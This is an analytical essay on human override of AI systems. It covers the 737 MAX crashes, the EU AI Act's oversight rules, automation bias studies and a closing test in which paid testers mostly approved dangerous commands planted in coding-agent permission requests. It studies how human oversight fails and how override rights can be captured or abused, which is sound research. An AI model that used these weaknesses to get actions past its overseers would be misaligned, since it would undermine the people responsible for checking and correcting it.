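# Legally required human override of AI systems as a source of failure and misuse

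## Human override of AI systems and how it can go wrong

Human override of an AI system means that a person sets aside its output or stops it altogether. Many laws and bills require companies and public bodies to make this possible for AI that could do serious harm; the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Software makes mistakes, some of them serious, and a person with the power to step in may catch one in time. But that person can also fail to step in, step in wrongly, or misuse the power for their own ends, so requiring human override may itself cause harm.

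### The Boeing 737 MAX

Much of the appeal of override comes from accidents in which people could not get control back from a machine. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, whose flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional software rather than AI, but it put the pilots in the situation that worries lawmakers. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. That sensor gave false readings on both flights,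 and on the Lion Air flight MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times.

The pilots could override MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor moving the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface MCAS was driving. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on its way to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain then left the switches out of his entry in the maintenance log. The next day's crew had no record of the switches being used, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Their aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff.

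The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the timeline. MCAS first pushed the nose down at 05:40:00, for nine seconds, and again at 05:40:20. At 05:40:35 the first officer called for the switches. Six seconds later the software commanded another push and the stabilizer did not move, so the override had worked. But the switches also disconnect the pilots' electric controls for the stabilizer, which left the crew with only a hand-operated wheel, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains. About a minute later the first officer tried to move the stabilizer by hand and reported that it was not working. At 05:43:11 the flight recorder registered two brief electric inputs from the pilots that moved the stabilizer,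 which could happen only with the power back on. Nine seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, into a dive that reached 40 degrees.

Writers on automation have mostly concluded from the 737 MAX crashes that people need to be able to override automated systems. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) uses the case to argue that systems must always allow their users to do so. OODA Loop, a technology commentary site, called for mandatory override in every system that affects lives, and added that the override must not depend on the software that is failing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the pilots of both flights as unable to override the system before impact. That is not quite right for the Ethiopian flight, whose crew did override MCAS but then could not fly the aircraft in the state the override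 had left it. Override was also not the only issue on the Lion Air flight, for which Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

A law that lets people override machines also gives that power to people who intend harm, such as the co-pilot who deliberately flew Germanwings flight 9525 into a mountainside in 2015. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats MCAS as a case of excessive automation, but it also warns that excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. As an example of a sensible limit, it notes that pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

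### Correcting an output and stopping a system

Strictly speaking, an override is a person's act of disregarding, changing or reversing an AI system's output, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the scoring model rejected. A halt is a person's act of interrupting or shutting down the whole system, as when a bank switches the model off. The override right is the permission and the technical means to do either. The overseer is the person responsible for watching the system and overriding or halting it when needed.

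Article 14 of the AI Act lists the power to override a system's output separately from the power to halt the system (European Commission). The power to halt may also lie outside the organisation that runs the system. In July 2026, two members of the US House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let homeland security officials order firms to shut down dangerous models (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

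In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model an AI system as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a human, and they examine whether the human's reply can change the result. If the human can only say "proceed" or "stop", the program computes a fixed function, *g*, and the outcome for any case *x* is either *g(x)* or nothing. Even a knowledgeable overseer cannot replace *g(x)* with a better answer. They call this trivial monitoring. If the program instead prepares material, *w(x)*, for a human whose reply becomes the output, the outcome is *f(w(x))*, where *f* is the human's judgement. This outcome can be better or worse than what the program would have produced alone. For example, a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject allows only trivial monitoring, while one that offers several routes leaves the final choice to the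 driver.

An overseer needs only to recognise that something is wrong to stop a process, but to correct an output, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, the overseer has to be about as capable as the machine at the task, and fewer people meet that standard as machines improve. However, a person who can only say yes or no has a passive job, and Chiodo and colleagues expect such people to be especially prone to fatigue, undue trust in the machine and a lack of courage. Stopping a system can also lose useful output, as when a hospital switches off a diagnostic system over one bad reading and loses the good readings too.

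### What an overseer needs

A legal right to intervene does not ensure that a person can intervene effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to serve that purpose. They argue that each condition is necessary and that the four together are sufficient.

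The overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The crew of Lion Air 610 had the switches but lacked this knowledge. The overseer also needs causal power, the ability to change the system's course or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide this power, and neither does an office that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. The overseer must also have self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. In their example, a person loses self-control after watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles for hours in which nothing happens, because any normal mind would wander. Threats can also take away self-control, since an overseer under threat carries out someone else's decision. Finally, the overseer needs fitting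 intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of color fails this condition, but may meet all the others.

Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, power and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for this link. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. An organisation that gives its overseers no meaningful choice should probably not expect them to feel responsible for the results.

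Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but leave open how much is enough for a given job, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Their conditions also interact, because better training, better information and a stronger override make a well-meaning overseer more useful and a malicious one more dangerous by about as much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to prevent people with ill intentions from doing the job badly, and suggests making the work motivating and satisfying so that good intentions are more likely. That seems a reasonable way to help a bored reviewer, but it would do little to stop a saboteur.

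### How a required override can do harm

In their legal study *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that decision-making systems that combine people and algorithms have problems of their own and need their own regulation. They describe a mistake that policymakers keep making, the "MABA-MABA trap". Policymakers notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a human to make up for it, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

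It may instead go wrong in any of these ways:

- In a missed override, the overseer lets a wrong output stand. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says, which Sterz and colleagues consider especially likely where the system is usually right.
- In a mistaken override, the overseer reverses a correct output in good faith. A doctor may trust her own reading of a scan over the system's better one.
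- Overriding can become routine. The overseer stops judging case by case and reverses outputs out of habit, and a bad reversal then looks like all the others.
- An abusive override is an override or halt that someone makes for a purpose outside the one that justified the right. The motive can be petty: some people in badly designed jobs overwrite outputs just to feel needed.
- An intruder can capture the override right, by breaking into the overseer's tools or by bribing or threatening the overseer. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, who include staff of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, have in mind criminals who want a ransom and foreign governments that attack a country's infrastructure.
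- A halt can itself do damage, because people depend on the system or because it has no safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. The switches on the Ethiopian flight had this defect: they stopped MCAS and took the pilots' electric controls with it.

When an overseer fails to override a wrong output, the override right has not by itself made anything worse, because the system would have produced the same output with nobody watching. Missed overrides still belong on this list because someone else may have dropped a precaution because an overseer was there, in which case the right has made things worse.

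### What counts against a legal requirement

That qualification applies more widely. A harm that someone does through an override counts against the law only if it would not have happened without the law. It then has to be set against the harm that override prevents. Let *D* be the damage that people do through override rights, including errors that slip through because others relied on an overseer, and let *P* be the damage that override prevents. Write *D₁* and *P₁* for a world with the legal requirement and *D₀* and *P₀* for the same world without it. The requirement does more harm than good when

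*D₁ − D₀ > P₁ − P₀*.

An override law is responsible only for harms and benefits that would not have occurred without it, and people on each side of the argument tend to forget this about one or the other. A factory robot would almost certainly have a stop button without any law, since no sensible buyer would accept one that lacked it. The law therefore deserves neither blame when a prankster uses the button to halt the production line nor credit when a supervisor uses it to save a worker's hand. By contrast, a vendor might well sell an admissions model that gives staff no way to change individual rankings, so the law could fairly be credited with the injustices that staff correct and blamed for the ones they commit by changing rankings.

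Prevented harm is also much harder to see. The flight to Jakarta is well known because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Otherwise, few people outside the airline would have heard of its safe landing and incomplete log entry. Counting published incidents therefore tends to overstate *D* and understate *P*. Sterz and colleagues take the critics of oversight seriously but still find cases in the literature where human operators caught the errors of automated systems, and they call the record mixed.

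Many systems would have an off switch anyway, so the case against a mandate rests on what the mandate adds. First, it makes the override harder to remove. A company that finds its overseers introduce more errors than they correct can withdraw a voluntary override, but it needs the legislature's help to withdraw a compulsory one. (This also stops a company from dropping a useful override because it is slow and expensive.) Second, a mandate makes systems more alike. If every firm in a market has to build the same kind of function, an attacker who learns to abuse one has a head start on the rest, and Ditz and colleagues expect oversight to become a more attractive target as it spreads. Third, a mandate gives more people access. Overseers work shifts, take holidays and change jobs, so each system needs several, each with credentials that a thief could use.

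Which addition I worry least about measuring and most about ignoring would be a matter of taste. Critics stress reliance by others.

 

Reliance on human oversight is the hardest of its added risks to measure and may be the largest. Many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a person is checking it, according to a complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for one result, in which the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and the faulty system stays in use. The 737 MAX had a version of the reliance problem before it carried passengers. Boeing and its regulators approved the design on the assumption that crews could recognise and override a malfunction within a few seconds, Fortune (2020) reported. Federal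 guidelines assumed four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic, but Boeing still let a single sensor drive the system and expected pilots to contain any fault. A statute that guarantees an overseer for every high-risk system encourages designers and regulators to make the same assumption.

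## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight only for the systems it classes as high-risk, and those requirements do not yet apply. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU's legislators postponed them until December 2027. No regulator has enforced them, and no court has had to decide what they mean.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarizes as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment,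 essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview, and a recruiter at the chain checks the rankings. The firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer. Employment is one of the eight areas, so the tool is high-risk unless the firm can claim an exception.

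The law firm Paul Weiss lists four exceptions in Article 6(3), for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, then documents the assessment and registers the system. Systems that profile people cannot qualify, and a tool that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them.

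Under the draft guidelines, the recruiter's final say does not take the firm's tool out of the high-risk category. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the point, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect its classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* applies the same reasoning to recruitment. According to the draft, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

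This closes a loophole. If a human signature lowered the classification, firms would have a reason to employ people who only sign. Under the draft, a hiring tool is just as high-risk whether or not the recruiter can overturn its rankings, and a firm that supplies one whose rankings can't be overturned also has a compliance problem. The draft is not binding. The European Commission published it on May 19, 2026, and Paul Weiss was still waiting for the final text in late July.

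The Act is weaker in its exceptions. According to Data Protection Report, the type of human involvement may help a provider show that its system does only procedural or preparatory work, and a system that qualifies for an exception needs no oversight under Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a human decision can still sway that decision, because people defer to its suggestions. The exceptions set no standard for what the human must do, and no authority checks the provider's claim before sale. Laux and Ruschemeier would let a provider use an exception only after checking its system against the Act's safeguards on automation bias.

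Applicants also have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a 2023 case about the credit scorer SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision depended decisively on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even when a person had real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, the supermarket chain could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions if its recruiter in practice follows the ranking.

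### Article 14

Article 14 applies mostly to providers. Its first paragraph requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim of this oversight, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

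The third paragraph of Article 14 lets a provider build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm could build a button that moves an applicant up the list. It could also write in the manual that a recruiter should read every rejected application, which would cost the firm nothing but require the chain to pay for a lot of recruiters' time.

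The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that the tool scores career breaks badly.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 may not mean an 80 percent chance of doing well in the job.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can interview the applicant in 200th place.
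- Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product needs less. Article 14 also doesn't define a safe state, which can be hard to identify even for a hiring tool. If a recruiter stops the tool halfway through a batch, half the applicants have no scores, and software that treats a missing score as zero would put them at the bottom of the list.

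The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because one person can block a match by refusing to confirm it, the rule helps protect people from false matches but does not stop an officer from suppressing a correct one.

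The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Those are probably the fields in which a false match does the most damage. The rule does not cover the recruiter's decisions at all, so one person can accept or reverse any ranking.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must follow the tool's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Before using the tool on existing staff, for example for promotions, it would have to inform them and their representatives.

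The competence requirement has mattered more since July 2026, because legislators have weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26 still applies to overseers of high-risk systems.

Articles 14 and 26 cover two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer, knowledge and causal power, fairly well. They partly address a third, self-control, through the clause on automation bias and the word "support". Neither article addresses the fourth, the overseer's intentions. The chain therefore has to check that its recruiter is competent, but not whether the recruiter is related to any of the applicants.

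Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them and, in some cases, to stop using them. If an organization has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The article makes no exception for harm that the suspension itself might cause. Suspending a hiring tool mostly gives recruiters more applications to read, but the same rule applies to a system that helps run a power grid, where suspension could do more harm.

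### The clause on automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had pointed to experiments on misplaced trust in machines, but the final recitals do not mention them.

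The Act warns overseers about automation bias but not about algorithm aversion, people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Automation bias leads to missed overrides, and algorithm aversion to mistaken ones. Laux and Ruschemeier think that warning against only one of these errors could push providers too far the other way. The safest course for a provider may be to make overseers doubt the system, for instance by displaying warnings about its reliability. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the people the decisions concern. For example, a strong applicant whom a hiring tool ranked correctly could lose an interview because the provider's warnings led the overseer to distrust the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, and preferred human error to a shift of power towards machines.

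Their other main criticism is that the clause places the duty on the provider alone. Psychologists trace automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task and whether anyone holds the person accountable. The software firm controls the interface and the instructions, but the chain controls most of the rest. If the chain gives its recruiter 400 rankings to check in an afternoon, a warning on the screen will not help much.

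Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty anyway, because what training and support are necessary under Article 26 depends on the risks Article 14 describes. That reading is sensible, but it is an inference, and a regulator who wanted to fine the chain for overworking its recruiter would have to defend it. They also argue that a provider complies only if its warning to overseers about the bias works, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

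Most breaches of the Act by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But proving that human oversight did not work would be hard, because one bad decision rarely shows bias and re-running a recruiter's work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at time stamps for signs that the overseer was approving outputs without reading them.

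A court would also need to know what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which the provider treats its tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test by one applicant. The recruiter does not have to treat that result as unfair, but does have to follow EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on ratios. If the recruiter accepts the list, an expert could not easily say whether the recruiter should have overridden it.

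### Whether anyone checks the overrides

Much of the risk in an override right depends on what happens after someone uses it. The answer in the Act is surprisingly thin.

High-risk systems must log events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty.

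The Act does not expressly require overrides to be logged. It arguably implies such a requirement, since a run of reversals is among the best signs that a system is going wrong. But the article on logging is about tracing how the system functions, and an override may happen outside the system. For example, a recruiter who ignores the ranking and phones the applicant in 200th place leaves no record in the tool. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require logs to identify people, but they did so only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify those who verified a match.

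The Act is probably best read as requiring a provider to log overrides made through its own interface, but not to record who made them or why. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for catching a pattern, since a recruiter who quietly favours friends might do it only twice a year. Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which could be longer, but someone has to decide that a longer period is appropriate.

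*Justification.* Overseers don't have to give reasons for an override. People affected by high-risk decisions can obtain an explanation under Article 86, but only if the decision was based on the system's output. If the recruiter rejects someone the tool ranked first, the chain could argue that the decision wasn't based on the output. The applicant might then have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone the tool rejected.

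The Act does not cap overrides, and it requires a second person only under the biometric rule. Article 14 provides for override "in any particular situation". Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so the chain could require a manager's approval for unusual reversals. If that requirement were too restrictive, the recruiter would no longer have the authority that Article 26 requires, but the Act does not specify where that limit lies.

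The Act requires the chain to monitor the tool but not the recruiter who can override it. Even the duty to suspend use applies only when following the tool's instructions creates a danger, and a recruiter who abuses the right to override is presumably not following them.

A provider could fill most of these gaps on its own. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so if the software firm wrote that recruiters must record a reason for each reversal and that a manager must review the reversals every month, the chain would have to comply. The firm may not want to add these requirements, because a competing product with a shorter manual would be easier to sell. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* gives good advice that goes further than the text of the Act: deployers should be able to show a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and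 a record of what happened.

### Misuse and security

The provisions on risk management and cybersecurity could in principle cover people who abuse an override right. They do so only partly.

Providers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces the definition, which covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A recruiter could foreseeably use the override to move a cousin to the top of the list. It is less clear that this counts as using the system outside its intended purpose, since the recruiter could say that the override function is for setting aside rankings.

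The Act is also unclear about whether providers must reduce risks from misuse. Article 9(2) requires them to evaluate those risks, but requires countermeasures only for the risks they identified under intended use. Article 9(5) requires them to reduce all the risks evaluated under paragraph 2 as far as technically feasible, which seems to include risks from misuse. A cautious provider would follow the broader wording.

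Article 9(4) is the closest the Act comes to addressing the risk that a required override can itself create, though providers must identify that risk themselves. It requires them to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact when they choose risk management measures. Those requirements include human oversight and cybersecurity, so a provider that adds an override function to satisfy Article 14 should therefore check whether it also gives attackers a new way in.

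Article 15's cybersecurity rule, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The rule would cover a hacker who broke into the hiring tool through a software flaw, but not the recruiter, who is authorised and doesn't need a flaw. It is less clear whether it covers a thief who logs in with the recruiter's stolen password, since the thief is unauthorised but may be exploiting the recruiter rather than the system. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make systems robust, which may help with the safe state that Article 14 leaves undefined.

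### Standards and dates

Technical standards should eventually make the Act's requirements more concrete. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all relevant biases, so that the duty can change with the evidence.

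The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes many of the standards and guidelines as still in development. Until a standard on oversight is available, providers have little beyond the wording of Article 14 to help them judge how much oversight is enough.

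The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, including the hiring tool, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027. The Commission had proposed to tie the new dates to when the standards arrived, but according to Paul Weiss the legislators chose fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready. The main rules no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

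Providers of older systems get more time to comply, and some may never have to. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The supermarket chain is a private company, so if the software firm launches its tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, the Act will not require the firm to give the recruiter a way to override a ranking.

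## Why overseers let wrong outputs stand

A recruiter who can override a ranking may still approve a bad one. Sometimes the cause is carelessness, but many oversight jobs make approval the sensible choice on almost any given day, even for someone who cares about the result.

### Why approval is the easy choice

Suppose a clerk who reviews an AI system's decisions on welfare claims needs ten minutes to check each one properly. If the system gets one claim in 200 wrong, the clerk must check for about 33 hours per error. If the system improves to one error in 2,000, that rises to about two months of full-time work, and the clerk learns from nearly all of it that checking finds nothing. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has an interest in the subject, but the clerk's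 arithmetic supports the point.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that overseers are able to do the task. The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. People also tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and a 2017 aviation study cited in the paper found that time pressure can make this tendency worse.

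Then there is blame. According to TechDispatch, overseers may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a probability *r* that the system has wrongly refused a claim. If the clerk overrides the refusal and the system was right, the clerk alone takes the blame, *B*. If the clerk approves the refusal and the system was wrong, the clerk shares the blame with whoever built and bought the system, and takes a smaller amount, *b*. Overriding is the safer choice for the clerk only when

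*r* > *B* / (*B* + *b*).

If a clerk reviewing an AI system's refusals would be blamed equally for a wrong override and for letting a wrong refusal stand, the clerk should override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the clerk needs to be 80 percent sure that the system is wrong. A clerk who is 70 percent sure will then let the refusal stand, and paying closer attention would not change that.

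TechDispatch describes an algorithm that Poland's job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

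### Missing a problem and following bad advice

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that separates it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice when they should not, as when a radiologist reports a tumour in a healthy breast because the software marked one, despite contrary evidence on the screen.

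An organisation has to deal with omission and commission errors differently. To catch omissions, someone has to check cases where no alarm has gone off, which is most of them. To avoid commission errors, overseers need time and a reason to weigh the evidence they already have.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to TechDispatch's summary, Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people often followed a system's recommendations even when these conflicted with their training or other information they had. Most recent experiments also test these commission errors, probably because it is easy to plant bad advice and see who takes it.

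### Experts with wrong advice in front of them

Some of the largest effects appear when radiologists read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI. In a hospital, a product that was wrong on 30 percent of cases might not keep their trust for long.

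Wang and colleagues (2023) found a milder result with knee scans. They had 40 clinicians diagnose ligament tears from 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. In 45.5 percent of the remaining mistakes, a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. Bauer interprets this figure as showing that the AI Act's clause on automation bias fails in just the way lawmakers anticipated.

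The 45.5 percent attributed to automation bias is a share of a much smaller number of errors, because the AI corrected 833 diagnoses and spoiled 132. Clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong matters more for oversight. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of readings, and clinicians still reached the right answer in about two-thirds of those. When a clinician had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong, the clinician gave up the right answer about one time in four. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so an employer who asks overseers whether they defer too much is unlikely to get a useful answer.

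Chatbots may be harder to resist because they can justify a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but untested. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

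Only about 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and half the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. The effect on doctors who read a bad recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points. But the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every doctor in it had access to the chatbot.

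### Discriminatory advice

Lawmakers also want overseers to catch discrimination, which is harder to see in a single case than a misread scan. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

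About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on the grades could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI as readily as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women.

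But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

This is consistent with the finding on discrimination. Advice that sways a few choices in a hundred, always in the same direction, is enough to turn a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men, so an overseer who distrusts a system can still pass on its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override.

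### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask for permission before taking an action, so users repeatedly decide whether to override them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests.

That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

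Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake would probably catch more dangerous commands. But a developer who caught twice as many would still approve nearly three in four.

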